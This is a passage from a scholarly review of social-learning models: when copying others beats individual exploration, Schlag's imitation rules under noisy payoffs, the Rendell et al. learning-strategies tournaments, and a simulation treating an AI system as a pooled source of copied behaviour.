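Later work mostly supports this reading. According to *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, models predict that conformity will evolve where environments vary in space and are linked by migration, and where individuals have more than two behaviours to choose from. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* makes the more general point that conformity benefits learners whose best option is the same as their sources' and harms those whose best option is different. After an unnoticed environmental change, conformity therefore harms every learner.

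Schultner and colleagues obtained results that do not fit all of the findings above. They simulated individuals who learn from their own rewards how much weight to give to what others do, how old they are and how well they are doing. In more variable environments these individuals gave less weight to the majority, and in very variable ones many came to prefer the minority. This is Henrich and Boyd's pattern, in an environment that changes over time. Whether conformity helps therefore depends on both volatility and how common the right behaviour usually is by the time individuals copy it.

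Copying by payoff suffers less from this problem, because a new behaviour can earn more while it is still rare. Schultner and colleagues' learners gave more weight to observed payoffs as the environment became more variable. The advantage is smaller in environments that vary from place to place. *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs when their environment* cites theory that copying by payoff evolves in such environments only if it costs no more than conformity.

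### Copying the old or the young

Age is easier to observe than payoffs. Whether it helps depends on the balance between survival and staleness described earlier, and Deffner and McElreath work out how that balance shifts over a lifetime. In a population of explorers who learn only when young, the share of individuals with the right behaviour after t further periods of life is

(1 − u)^t × z/(z + σ^t(1 − z)),

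where σ is again the relative survival rate of those with the wrong behaviour. The first factor is the chance that nothing has changed since they learned. The second rises towards 1 as those who learned badly die off, a process Deffner and McElreath call *demographic filtering*.

With their values (z = 0.5, u = 0.01, and survival rates of 0.93 and 0.85 per period), half of the young have the right behaviour. The share rises to about 70% at an age of about 23 periods, then falls to 65% at 40 and 54% at 60, so the best individuals to copy are of intermediate age. If the right behaviour improves fertility but not survival, individuals with the wrong behaviour die no faster than the rest, and sources get worse with every period of age.

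Copiers can pass on the gains from filtering. In this example, a population of explorers levels off after an environmental change with slightly more than 50% having the right behaviour, because filtering improves only the older age groups and the young still succeed only half the time. When copiers are present and behaviour affects survival, recovery is slower because few individuals explore, but eventually the whole population has the right behaviour. The average payoff still remains at the explorers' level.

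A strong preference for older sources nevertheless evolved only when copying was error-prone. Where the environment is stable and mistakes are deadly, nearly everyone is already right, so it hardly matters whom one copies. In the simulations with error-prone copying, 30% of attempts failed, which left enough mistakes for deaths to filter out. Letting adults keep learning also shifted the preference towards older sources, but even when all adults learned in every period, a pronounced preference for the old appeared only in a small range of conditions with moderate stability and a large survival advantage.

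The models do not include the effects of practice. If a skill takes years to master, older individuals may be better sources because they have had more time to learn it, regardless of what happens to those who fail.

### A source that learns from everyone

A copier might use a source that pools what everybody does instead of picking a single source. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) add such a pooled source to a population of explorers and copiers in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. They intend it as a very abstract AI system that has learned from what people have written.

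The population has 1,000 members, and at each step there is a 1% chance that the right behaviour changes. Individuals with the right behaviour survive the step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. Offspring of the survivors fill the gaps and inherit their parent's way of learning. Exploring succeeds with probability 0.66, but a penalty reduces this by 5% to 0.627. Copying has no penalty. After every step the AI system takes on the population's average, so if 58% of individuals have the right behaviour, someone who consults it acquires that behaviour with probability 0.58.

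Collins and colleagues track the share of individuals with the right behaviour. Because they count the exploration cost as a lower chance of success, this share corresponds to the average payoff in Rogers' model. It was 0.58 with explorers alone, with copiers, and with the AI system. Making other people costlier or less reliable to copy, which made the AI system comparatively better, did not change it. Pooling makes copying more convenient, but the pool contains only what explorers have contributed.

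They then tried several remedies. The first made the AI system unavailable whenever exploring had the better expected result. People relied on it much less, but the average stayed the same. Letting people see the AI system's answer and explore if it was wrong raised the average whether the chance of change per step was 1%, 10% or 50%, although the gain was smaller when change was very frequent. This is critical social learning with the AI system as the source. If the AI system is right 58% of the time, a person who can check its answer is right about 84% of the time, because they end up wrong only if both the answer and their own attempt are wrong.

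The two remedies differ in what the learner knows: a learner who decides beforehand can use only the source's average quality, to which the spread of copying already adjusts, while one who decides afterwards can use the quality of the particular answer. The second remedy therefore depends on people recognising wrong answers. The simulated learners always do, but Collins and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may take an AI model's output to be correct when it isn't.

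The remaining remedies concern the AI system itself. Updating it too rarely lowered the average, especially in a fast-changing environment, but beyond a certain frequency, more updates made little difference. Letting the system explore for itself raised the average substantially if its exploration cost was low and it usually succeeded, even when people accepted its answers unchecked. If its exploration cost was low but it usually failed, it explored often and spread its mistakes, which lowered the average unless people checked its answers.

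In a final variant, using the AI system reduces a person's ability to explore. Each consultation multiplies their chance of exploring successfully by 0.9, so seven consultations cut it by more than half. The average settles below the level that critical learners reach without this effect. It stays high if people can also copy one another, which has a higher cost but causes no loss of skill, because the population shifts towards human sources over time. A population already at the lower level recovers after the AI system is phased out.

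## Which copying rules work when payoffs are partly luck

Critical learners have to recognise a bad result, which is hard when payoffs are noisy. A learner who remembered many rounds could average out the noise. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1996; journal version 1998), the economist Karl Schlag asks what a learner can do with almost no memory.

In Schlag's model, individuals repeatedly choose among the same options. Each option has a fixed distribution of payoffs, which nobody knows. After every round, each individual sees which option one other individual used and what that individual earned. It then chooses again using only its own latest option and payoff and those it observed, because it remembers nothing from earlier rounds. In advance, it knows only the lowest and highest possible payoffs.

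Schlag looks for *improving* rules. A rule is improving if the expected payoff of a newcomer who takes the place of a random member never falls from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and however many individuals use each option. Equivalently, the population's expected average payoff never falls when everyone follows the rule. Some individuals can still lose by following it, for example by leaving the best option.

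### Copying whoever did better

One obvious rule is "copy if better", which means switching to the source's option if the source earned more and otherwise staying with your own. It works well if every option is equally noisy, because the user of the better option then usually earns more, so most switches are to the better option.

It can fail when one option is noisier than the other. Suppose option A always pays 0.7, while option B pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. B's average is 0.6, so A is better. But when an A-user and a B-user meet, the B-user has earned more with probability 0.6, so the A-user switches to B with that probability. The B-user switches to A with probability only 0.4, so the worse option spreads. In a large population that starts evenly divided and meets at random, fewer than 10% still use A after 11 rounds.

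Copy if better does not always favour gambles, because it spreads whichever option wins more often, regardless of the margin. If A always yielded 0.2 and B yielded 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, B would be twice as good on average, but A would spread because A-users would do better in 60% of their meetings with B-users.

### The proportional imitation rule

Schlag recommends the *proportional imitation rule* instead. Never copy someone who did worse, and copy someone who did better with probability

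(their payoff − yours)/(highest possible payoff − lowest possible payoff).

In the first example, payoffs can range from 0 to 1, so the denominator is 1. An A-user who meets a successful B-user copies with probability 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Since 60% of B-users are successful, A-users move to B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The other 40% of B-users earn nothing and copy an A-user with probability 0.7, so B-users move to A with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The net flow towards A is 0.10, which equals the difference between the two average payoffs.

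Suppose an A-user with payoff x meets a B-user with payoff y. The A-user's chance of moving minus the B-user's is (y − x) divided by the range, whichever of the two did better. Over many meetings, x and y average out to the mean payoffs of A and B, so the net flow depends only on the means.

Schlag proves that under every improving rule, the difference between the two switching probabilities must be proportional to the difference in payoffs. He compares an option that always pays x with one that sometimes pays more and sometimes less. The net flow must never go towards the option with the lower average, however small the difference, so the flows must cancel when the averages are equal. Only a proportional rule achieves this for every possible combination of payoffs. Under copy if better, the flows cancel when the risky option wins half the time, even if the averages differ.

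Several rules pass the test, and some need even less information. Under Schlag's *proportional reviewing rule*, you ignore the source's payoff and are more likely to take the source's option the lower your own payoff is. You can also ignore your own payoff and copy with a probability that rises in proportion to the source's, as the payoff-based copiers of Kendal and colleagues do. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the rules compare as follows.

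| Rule | Chance of copying | A-users who move to B | B-users who move to A | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy if better | 1 if the source earned more | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 to B |
| Proportional imitation | source's payoff − own, if positive | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.10 to A |
| Proportional reviewing | 1 − own payoff | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 to A |
| Source's payoff only | source's payoff | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 to A |

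No improving rule produces a larger net flow than the last three. Of these three, Schlag prefers proportional imitation because it involves the least switching, makes the population's average payoff vary least, and never leads anyone to copy a worse result.

Proportional imitation is safer but slower. Starting from an even split, it takes 22 rounds to bring 90% of the population to A, and the average payoff rises by only 0.0025 in the first round. If B always yielded 0.6, with no noise, copy if better would convert every B-user who met an A-user, while proportional imitation would convert one in ten of them.

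In a large population, the process approximates the *replicator dynamic*, a standard equation of evolutionary game theory in which an option's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Natural selection among inherited behaviours follows the same equation, but here the better option spreads by copying, without requiring births or deaths.

### Watching two others

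Watching a second source makes a copier more likely to see a gamble pay off, even though the extra information should help. If an A-user watches two B-users, the probability that at least one of them was lucky is 0.84, compared with 0.6 for a single B-user.

*Which one should I imitate?* (Schlag, 1996) tests two popular ways of using the extra observation. "Copy the best" is success-based copying that also counts the learner's own payoff. "Copy the best average" means averaging the payoffs seen for each option, including one's own, and taking the option with the highest average. Neither rule is improving. In one family of counterexamples, the worse option is the safe one. Suppose it always pays 0.2, while the other option pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The risky option is better, but under both rules the safe one gains users on average, whether one or two of the three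 individuals who watch each other start with it.

Schlag's alternative is the *adjusted proportional imitation rule*. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a learner who earned x and sees sources earning y and z copies the first with probability

(1 − z/2)(y − x)

if y is greater than x, and with probability zero otherwise. The chance of copying the second source follows by swapping y and z. If the other source earned nothing, the learner treats the successful one as under the one-source rule. If the other source earned 1, the chance is halved, which leaves room for copying the other source instead.

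The table shows, for each rule, the expected net number of switches among three individuals who each watch the other two. It uses the original example, where A always yields 0.7 and B yields 0.6 on average.

| Rule | One A-user, two B-users | Two A-users, one B-user |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best | 0.52 to B | 0.80 to B |
| Copy the best average | 0.92 to A | 0.80 to B |
| Copy only the best, with proportional probability | 0.03 to B | 0.08 to B |
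| Pick one source at random, then proportional imitation | 0.10 to A | 0.10 to A |
| Adjusted proportional imitation | 0.14 to A | 0.13 to A |

Copying the option with the best average payoff works when B is common enough for learners to see its failures. When A is common, learners mostly see B through a single user, who has a 60% chance of looking better than A. With random meetings in a large population, the two effects balance when about 53% use A, so A spreads no further.

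The third row shows that making the probability proportional is not enough if the learner considers only the top earner. Suppose a B-user who earned nothing sees another B-user who earned 1 and an A-user who earned 0.7. A learner who considers only the top earner stays with B, but under the adjusted rule the learner moves to A with probability 0.35. Without such moves, unlucky B-users would never switch to A when they also saw a B-user who had earned more. Schlag (1999), in *Which One Should I Imitate?*, therefore concludes that learners must sometimes copy the second most successful individual in a sample, though always with a lower probability than the most successful.

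A less successful source can affect the learner's choice even when the learner would never copy it. A learner who picks one source at random wastes the observation if that source did badly. Under the adjusted rule, the learner adds the unused probability of copying that source to the probability of copying the other, so the rule helps most when payoffs in the population are generally low.

Schlag identified rules for one source that no other improving rule ever beats, but no such rule exists for two sources. The adjusted rule is the best of the rules that always do at least as well as proportional imitation with one source. Other improving rules do better than it in some environments and worse in others.

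Copying the best of many sources makes the problem worse. In *Cultural and evolutionary dynamics with best-of-k learning when payoffs are uncertain*, Takahashi and Ihara (2019) study learners who sample k individuals at random and copy the one with the highest payoff. Such learning can spread an option that is worse on average but occasionally pays very well. Suppose A still pays 0.7, but the alternative pays 1 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If everybody copies the best of 20, about two learners per round copy each rare user of the alternative, because about 20 learners observe that user, who has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 1. The population settles with about 82% using the alternative, which pays 0.1 on average.

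### Copying someone with more experience

Proportional imitation treats the source as no better informed than the learner. In *Social Learning between Groups* (2022), Schlag drops this assumption and considers novices who watch experienced individuals. Everyone knows that the better option is more common among the experienced, but not how much more common.

Experienced individuals should never copy novices, because all the novices might be using the worse option, and one noisy payoff from each option is not enough to rule that out. Novices can safely use proportional imitation, but it makes them switch too rarely. Schlag proposes reversing it, so that novices always copy an experienced source who did better, and copy one who did worse with a probability of 1 minus the difference in payoffs (again on a scale from 0 to 1).

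Suppose the options are A and B from the original example, and half of the novices and 80% of the experienced individuals use A. After one round, 59% of novices use A under proportional imitation, 76% under the reversed rule and 80% if they always copy. If only half of the experienced individuals use A, the share of novices using A rises to 52.5% under either of the first two rules and stays at 50% if they always copy.

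Always copying is therefore best if the experienced know more, and useless if they don't. For payoffs of either 0 or 1, Schlag calculates how much a novice could lose by not knowing which case applies. Compared with using the better of the two rules, the novice can lose up to 0.25 per round by always copying, but at most 0.037 by using the reversed rule.

### What the guarantee depends on

An improving rule can only copy, because the requirement that nothing may ever go wrong rules out exploration. Even if a learner earns the lowest possible payoff and sees a source earn the same from the same option, the learner must not try another, because both may have been unlucky and every other option might always yield the minimum. If a third option always yielded 0.9 but nobody used it, the population would stay at 0.7 forever. In a finite population, an option that loses its last user is also lost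 for good. This does no harm in Schlag's model, where payoffs never change, but in a restless bandit the lost option might later become the best.

Real people are less cautious. Schlag mentions experiments by Malawski in which over 30% of participants switched to options other than the one they had just observed.

The learner also has to know the range of payoffs. Overestimating it only slows learning, so someone who thinks payoffs run from 0 to 10 switches a tenth as often. Underestimating it can reverse the result. If learners in the original example believe the range is only 0.4, A-users move to B with probability 0.45 and B-users move to A with probability 0.40, because a probability cannot exceed 1 however large the difference in payoffs. If payoffs have no upper limit, the only improving rules are those that leave the average unchanged, such as never switching.

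In the model, observing others does not reduce anyone's payoff, and each person in a pair is equally likely to see the other. If A-users saw B-users twice as often as B-users saw A-users, the flows in the example would be 0.36 towards B and 0.28 towards A, and B, the worse option, would spread even under proportional imitation. Such an imbalance could easily arise where people talk more about their winnings than their steady incomes.

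Finally, each option must be equally good for everyone. In *Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, Hedlund and Oyarzun (2016) let payoffs differ between types of individuals and find that copying always leads to one of two inefficiencies. One is that everyone adopts the same option, which is wasteful if different options suit different people.

The improving test may not suit every learner. Someone who has reason to think all options are about equally noisy would do better with the "copy if better" rule, accepting some risk of being wrong. Schlag deliberately excludes such judgements about noise, and suggests that a learner can use proportional imitation while gathering the information for a more elaborate rule.

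### When great success is a bad sign

In Schlag's model, a high payoff is some evidence that an option is good, even though it may be luck. Certain kinds of competition weaken that evidence. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which firms differ in both their average performance and how much it varies. As the number of competing firms grows, the winner is more likely to be the firm with the most variable performance, whatever its average.

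Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu went further in 2012 with a model in which the top performers are on average *less* able than those just below them. In the model, performance depends on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a popular song gets more airplay. Individuals differ more in the strength of this feedback than in ability. Denrell's intuition is that an extreme result suggests strong feedback more than exceptional ability.

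An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of all performers are skilled, and half of the skilled and half of the unskilled work in fields where success snowballs. In ordinary fields, skilled performers have a hit with probability 0.8 and unskilled ones with probability 0.2. In snowballing fields a hit is enormous, but early luck mostly decides who gets one, so the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45. An observer who copies someone with an enormous hit therefore gets a skilled source 55% of the time, compared with 80% for an observer who copies someone with an ordinary hit.

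Some evidence for the pattern comes from pop music. According to *A normative theory of luck*, Liu analysed 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. On average, acts that reached the top 20 got no higher than about 40 to 45 with their next single, and acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. Chart position is an imperfect measure of talent, though, since popularity also affects the next single.

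A copier would have to know how the feedback works to tell where the reversal occurs, so a general rule of copying the runner-up would be rash. In a survey of academics about the impact of published papers, *A normative theory of luck* found the reversal among moderately highly cited papers, not at the very top. Denrell and Liu's *The Outcome-Quality Dip* likewise shows that a product with a higher market share can have lower expected quality if buyers care about popularity as well as quality. These findings are consistent with Schlag's result, which assumes that a payoff depends only on the option and chance. When popularity raises payoffs, the payoffs a copier sees partly reflect earlier copying.

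People do not seem to make much allowance for luck. In *Imitation and luck* (2009), Offerman and Schotter had participants make a risky decision after looking at others who had already faced it. Participants tended to imitate the best performers, although this was not optimal in any of the tasks. According to the 2007 working paper, the experimenters ranked the earlier participants by success, and most people chose to look at lucky risk-takers and then imitated them. They could have looked at others whose choices would have helped them work out the problem.

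One task was a takeover game, in which a buyer bids for a company. Imitating successful bidders made the overbidding worse in a version where buyers tend to bid too much, but it helped in a version where they tend to bid too little.

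## A computer tournament of learning strategies

Each of the models so far compares a few learning rules chosen in advance. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) reports a tournament that tested many more, with a €10,000 prize for the computer program that learned best in a changing environment. The idea came from Robert Axelrod, whose tournaments had done much for the study of cooperation. The competition drew 104 programs, mostly from academics in a wide range of disciplines, though two pupils from a British school wrote the one that finished tenth.

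### The rules

The environment was a restless bandit with 100 options. Payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so most options paid little and a few paid a great deal. In every round, each payoff had a fixed probability of being replaced by a new draw from the same distribution. A population consisted of 100 simulated individuals, or agents, who started out knowing none of the options. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

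- *Innovate* revealed the exact payoff of a random option that the agent did not yet know.
- *Observe* revealed an option that another agent was using in that round, and roughly what it paid.
- *Exploit* meant using an option the agent already knew and collecting the payoff.

In the main set of conditions, 5% of observations gave the agent a random option instead of the one it had watched, and the observed payoff always contained some error.

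Only Exploit earned anything, so Innovate and Observe had the same cost, a round without income (c = s in Rogers' notation). Taken literally, Rogers' condition for copying to spread when rare then fails whenever the environment changes at all.

Agents died with probability 1/50 per round, which gave them an average life of 50 rounds. Another agent's offspring took each dead agent's place, and an agent's chance of being the parent was proportional to its average payoff per round of life. Offspring inherited their parent's strategy, except that one in 50 switched to another strategy in the same simulation. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of 10,000 rounds.

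In the opening stage, each pair of strategies met in 20 simulations, with each strategy starting as the established one in half of them and as the invader in the rest. After further contests among the top 24, the best ten competed all at once in a final. The organisers ran the final 14,000 times under 280 combinations of conditions, and another 1,000 times under conditions drawn at random. Both sets produced the same ranking.

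### What the successful strategies had in common

Scores in the pairwise stage ranged from 0.02 to 0.89. Rendell and colleagues used regression to find which properties of a strategy predicted its score. The effects below are standardised, so their sizes can be compared.

| Property of the strategy | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Share of learning moves that were Observe | 0.42 |
| Variance in the number of rounds before first exploiting | −0.42 |
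| Share of all moves spent learning | −0.17 |
| Average number of rounds between learning moves | 0.16 |
| Whether it estimated how often payoffs change | −0.07 (not significant) |

Together, these properties account for about three-quarters of the variation in scores (adjusted R² = 0.76). Other things being equal, a strategy that learned only by observing scored 0.43 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one that learned only by innovating. The variance in the delay matters because some strategies occasionally left an agent learning for much too long before it earned anything.

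Successful strategies learned rarely and timed their learning well. When an environmental change lowered the population's average payoff, the finalists increased their share of learning moves within three rounds. Between changes, they mostly exploited what they already knew. Strategies that finished around 80th responded much less closely to drops in payoff.

### Why observing paid

Agents normally exploit the best option they know, so an observer learns the best option known to the agent it copies, while an innovator learns a random one. With exponentially distributed payoffs, the average payoff of the best of two random options is 1.5 times that of a single random option, rising to 1.8 times for the best of three and 2.9 times for the best of ten. The observer gets this advantage without choosing whom to copy or seeing the payoff. Rendell and colleagues call this filtering. When they changed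 the simulation so that observers could not benefit from it, copying did poorly. Rogers' model leaves out filtering, so its condition for copying to spread does not apply to the tournament.

The filtering had to make up for many wasted moves. In the pairwise stage, 53% of observations added nothing to the observer's repertoire, mostly because it already knew the option. Finding a new option therefore took about two rounds of observing but only one of innovating. An innovator finds two options in two rounds, and the better one yields 1.5 times the average payoff. One successful observation of a source that knows three options yields 1.8 times the average. *Interactive Restless Multi-armed Bandit Game and Swarm Intelligence Effect* likewise assumes that innovating in effect cost more than observing, although both took one round.

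Copied information also had less opportunity to become outdated. Unlike in Rogers' model, the agents being copied in the tournament learned an option's current payoff by using it, and a sensible agent soon switched to something else if the payoff had fallen. Even when an option had passed through many agents, the latest one had just tested it.

In *Blackboxing*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2016) uses this constant testing to question how the tournament defined learning. An agent that exploits performs an action, experiences the outcome and corrects its record of the option's payoff. Psychologists would call that trial-and-error learning, but the tournament did not count it as learning. Innovate, by contrast, resembles no known form of individual learning if it reveals an exact payoff without any action. When Heyes plotted scores against the share of *all* moves spent observing, the positive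 relationship disappeared, and the few strategies that observed a lot seemed to do worse.

Heyes acknowledges that this new plot does not show that exploring beats copying. Agents earn only by exploiting, so any strategy that spends many rounds observing gives up income, no matter how useful its observations are. But the objection does change what the winners represent. They copied to find new options and then tested those options by using them, so they resemble critical social learners more than Rogers' copiers.

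### How the winner used the age of information

Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap's *discountmachine* won both the pairwise stage and the final. It learned almost entirely by observing. *Mental time travel, memory and the social learning strategies tournament* (Fogarty, Rendell and Laland, 2012) reports that *discountmachine* could innovate only in the founding generation of a simulation.

Its main distinction was how it treated old information. Suppose an agent last recorded an option's payoff as x, τ rounds ago. Let u be its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any one round, and m its estimate of the average payoff of all options. Discountmachine then expected the option to pay

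x(1 − u)^τ + m(1 − (1 − u)^τ).

The factor (1 − u)^τ is the chance that nothing has changed, as in Rogers' break-even calculation. If the payoff has changed, the best guess for its new value is the average, m. For example, with x = 10, m = 2 and u = 0.05, the expected payoff is 6.8 after ten rounds and 3.7 after thirty, so an agent should prefer an option it has just seen pay 7 to one that paid 10 ten rounds ago. If u were 0.01, the older option would be worth 9.2, so the agent should stay with it.

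The agent estimated u from its own history by dividing the number of payoff changes it had noticed by the number of rounds it had known the options. It discounted information from observing more heavily when the environment seemed more volatile. It also compared the likely future gains from further learning with what it could earn by continuing to exploit. As a result, it spread its learning more evenly over agents' lives than any other finalist.

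The runner-up, *intergeneration*, used the same formula, but no other finalist did. Some entries discounted at a fixed rate instead. *SpyNWork* ignored anything it had not updated in the last 25 rounds, which amounts to assuming a 4% chance of change per round. The actual chance in the main pairwise contests was 1%, so *SpyNWork* probably discarded a lot of good information, and it came 34th. But *dynamicAspirationLevel*, which also used a fixed rule, came third in that stage. It reduced the value of every option by a set amount each round.

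Fogarty and colleagues sorted all 104 entries by how they used memory. Entries that used the past to predict future changes, or gave older information less weight, had the highest median score and took ten of the top twenty places. Heyes calls this analysis post hoc and informal because the researchers do not explain how they assigned entries to the top category. The regression is another reason for caution, because estimating the rate of change had no detectable benefit once the other properties were held constant. Such an estimate may help mainly by improving the timing of learning.

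### Taking away observing, errors and competitors

Rendell and colleagues tested how much copying contributed to discountmachine's success by rerunning the final under the random conditions with a version that learned only by innovating. That version came last, and in a direct contest with the original it could not establish itself until the chance of each payoff changing in a round reached 50%. Copiers took over in all but extremely volatile environments, whereas Rogers' model predicts that explorers and copiers will coexist.

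More frequent or larger copying errors also hardly affected the ranking. Discountmachine and intergeneration swapped places when the environment was more stable, or when agents could observe several others at once.

Copiers need a source of new options, and in the tournament copying errors provided one. An agent that copied wrongly acquired a random option but recorded the payoff of the option it had observed. If that payoff was high, the agent had reason to try the random option, and so explored by mistake. When the organisers removed these errors from the final, discountmachine and intergeneration still came first and second, because other finalists continued to innovate. But when each strategy had a population to itself and there were no copying errors, the three finalists that learned only by observing could not keep their payoffs high.

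Even with the errors, the winning strategies were poor ones for a whole population to adopt. Rendell and colleagues simulated each finalist in a population by itself and found that the better a strategy had done in competition, the lower its population's average payoff tended to be. Some lower-ranked finalists earned more by themselves than the mixed population did when all ten competed. These strategies combined observing with innovating, which made them open to invasion by free-riding copiers. This fits Kendal and colleagues' conclusion that selection favours whichever copying rule can survive with the fewest explorers.

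The results count against the claim that copying never raises the average payoff. In simulations with the ten finalists, average payoffs were slightly higher when observing made up more of the learning (r = 0.16). Among poorly performing strategies, the correlation was strongly negative (r = −0.71). Rendell and colleagues conclude that copying raises the average payoff when individuals use it strategically.

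The positive correlation is weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in average payoffs. It also depends on copying errors, and became negative (r = −0.30) when the organisers removed them. All ten finalists did at least half of their learning by observing, so the populations living alone do not provide Rogers' comparison with pure explorers. The safest reading is that well-timed copying can raise the average payoff as long as something keeps introducing new options, but competition can favour more copying than is good for the population.

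### What copying does to a population's knowledge

In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) reran the final and found that a population that relied on copiers usually knew more options, even though copiers mostly pass on what others already know. They counted an option as known if at least one living agent had it in its repertoire, and as in use if at least one agent was exploiting it.

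The number of known options rose with the share of learning done by observation. Once that share passed about 70%, populations generally knew all 100 options. But they used fewer of them, and in some populations most agents used only one or two. Knowledge could then last for tens and sometimes hundreds of generations, while the options in use changed quickly because agents with good strategies dropped any option that gave a lower payoff than expected.

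Copying makes knowledge last longer. An option known to only one agent disappears when that agent dies, but it survives if several agents know it, so even rare innovations and copying errors can accumulate. Copying still depends on these innovations and errors to supply new options. In additional simulations with 10,000 possible options, the population knew the most when it learned partly by innovating, and its knowledge fell almost to zero when agents only observed and never made mistakes.

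These results are mostly correlations, because the organisers did not directly set the share of observing in the reruns of the final. That share depended on the conditions and on which strategies did well. Even after the organisers accounted for the conditions and the total amount of learning, though, the share of observing helped to predict how much a population knew.

A large stock of known options makes a population less vulnerable to volatility. When the payoff of the option in use drops, agents can switch to another that they or somebody else already knows. Earlier models had led Rendell and colleagues to expect that heavy copying would prevent agents from keeping up with change, and they suggest that this stock of options is why it did not. However, the payoff of an unused option may also have changed, so an agent that returns to it may be relying on outdated information.

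The uniform behaviour also shows why it is risky to infer copying rules from what a population does. These agents could not deliberately copy the majority, yet most of them often ended up doing the same thing because they had all found the same high-payoff option.

### Choosing the source, and improving what one copies

Agents in the 2010 tournament could not recognise each other, and the Observe move assigned them sources at random. The tournament therefore tested when to copy and how to use the information, but not whom to copy. It did not compare success-based and conformist copying, and a strategy that did well in it might lose to one that chose its sources.

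*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries, that removed this restriction in some of its contests. In those contests, strategies could choose whom to copy based on individuals' age, total payoff, number of offspring or how often others had observed them. All this information contained errors. Across the tournament, strategies again scored higher if more of their learning was social and lower if they spent more time learning.

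Miu and colleagues concentrate on a different addition, a move called *Refine*, which let an agent improve an option it already knew. Like other learning, it took up a round in which the agent earned nothing. After about ten improvements, an option had a higher payoff than the best unimproved one, and agents that copied the option also acquired its improvements. Later changes in the option's basic payoff did not affect the improvements, so this part of what agents copied never became outdated.

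Refining benefited the population but usually not the agent that did it. Strategies that refined a lot tended to do badly, although the top four all refined under restricted conditions. The winner, again by Cownden and Lillicrap, stopped refining when it estimated that the available options were already highly refined. Once options were highly refined, a simple strategy that observed once and then exploited the result for life could invade a population of sophisticated refiners. This strategy was at a disadvantage where there had been little refinement, because a randomly chosen source was likely to be using a poor option.

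Refinement also reduced the variety that copying had preserved in the earlier tournament. *Understanding Human Culture* (Miu, 2017) reports that in the pairwise contests with refinement, populations ended up knowing around 40 of the 100 options and using only three or four. Once agents had copied a highly refined option, they had little reason to learn or remember anything else.

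## Simulations of copying the successful, copying the majority and switching between them

The 2010 tournament left open whether it is better to copy the most successful individual or the majority. Yaman and colleagues simulated both rules in a restless bandit. They describe the problem as a trade-off between performance, meaning the payoffs a population collects, and exploration cost. Each rule had its own weakness, so they designed a third that switches between exploring and the two kinds of copying. They call this *meta-control*, a neuroscience term for the brain's switching between ways of learning.

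### Before and after a reversal

The simplest simulations have two options with normally distributed payoffs that average 1 and 0.4. Explorers choose at random 10% of the time, so even those who know the better option average only 0.97. Copiers avoid this loss but act on information that is one round old in some simulations and 20 rounds old in others. The options swap payoffs after 200 of the 400 rounds.

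One population contains only explorers, another mixes explorers with success-based copiers, and a third mixes explorers with conformists. After every round, individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and a few offspring switch from exploring to copying or vice versa. A population can therefore adapt through changes in its members' choices or in its mix of explorers and copiers.

Yaman and colleagues ran the simulations with low noise, where both options had a standard deviation of 0.05, and with high noise, where the worse option's standard deviation was 0.5. They compared average payoffs just after the reversal and at the end.

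| | Rounds 200–250 | Rounds 350–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise | Success-based copying does best | Both copying rules do about equally well, and better than exploring alone |
| Noisy worse option | Success-based copying is ahead of conformity | Conformity is ahead of success-based copying |

Success-based copying reacts quickly because only one explorer needs to find the better option. When payoffs are not noisy and the options have just swapped, an explorer who tries the newly better option earns about 1 while everyone else earns about 0.4. Every success-based copier follows as soon as the lag allows. With ten explorers who still favour the old option, there is a 40% chance in any round that at least one tries the better one. A lag of 20 rounds removes most of this advantage, and success-based copiers then behave much like conformists.

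Conformists adapt less easily because, when they make up more than half of the population, the majority they follow is themselves, so they stay with the old option whatever the explorers discover. They can change only after natural selection has made them a minority. This can happen fast, because a conformist on the wrong option earns 0.4 and an explorer who has found the right one earns 0.97. Once the explorers have switched, conformists fall from 90% of the population to a minority within three rounds of reproduction. Explorers also take time to switch. After a single successful try of the new option, an explorer's estimate for the old one takes about eight rounds to fall below its estimate for the new one. In the simulations, the share of explorers rose after the reversal until most individuals had the right option, and then conformists took over again.

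This recovery depends on replacing individuals. A committee or village with a conformist majority would never leave the old option if its members stayed and kept the same rule.

Noise undermines success-based copying because the top earner is often using the worse option. Suppose 100 individuals choose between the two options of the noisy simulation. If half of them use each option, the top earner is on the worse one about 98% of the time. Even if 95 use the better option, the top earner is among the other five in about a third of rounds. A success-based copier then averages 0.81, which is less than an explorer gets, so it makes sense that explorers came to outnumber success-based copiers in the noisy simulations. The explorers probably also explain part of the faster recovery after the reversal, since a population that is mostly explorers adapts as fast as explorers do.

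Yaman and colleagues also solved a version of the model with equations instead of simulating individuals. In that version, success-based copiers always get the payoff of the best option, so only the simulations show how noise affects them.

As a benchmark, the researchers let copiers learn from an imaginary source that always chose correctly. Both copying rules did about as well as this benchmark in the low-noise environment, but only conformity did in the noisy one. Copying a source that was right 90% of the time did about as well as exploring. Copying a random individual brought no gain with little noise and a loss with more.

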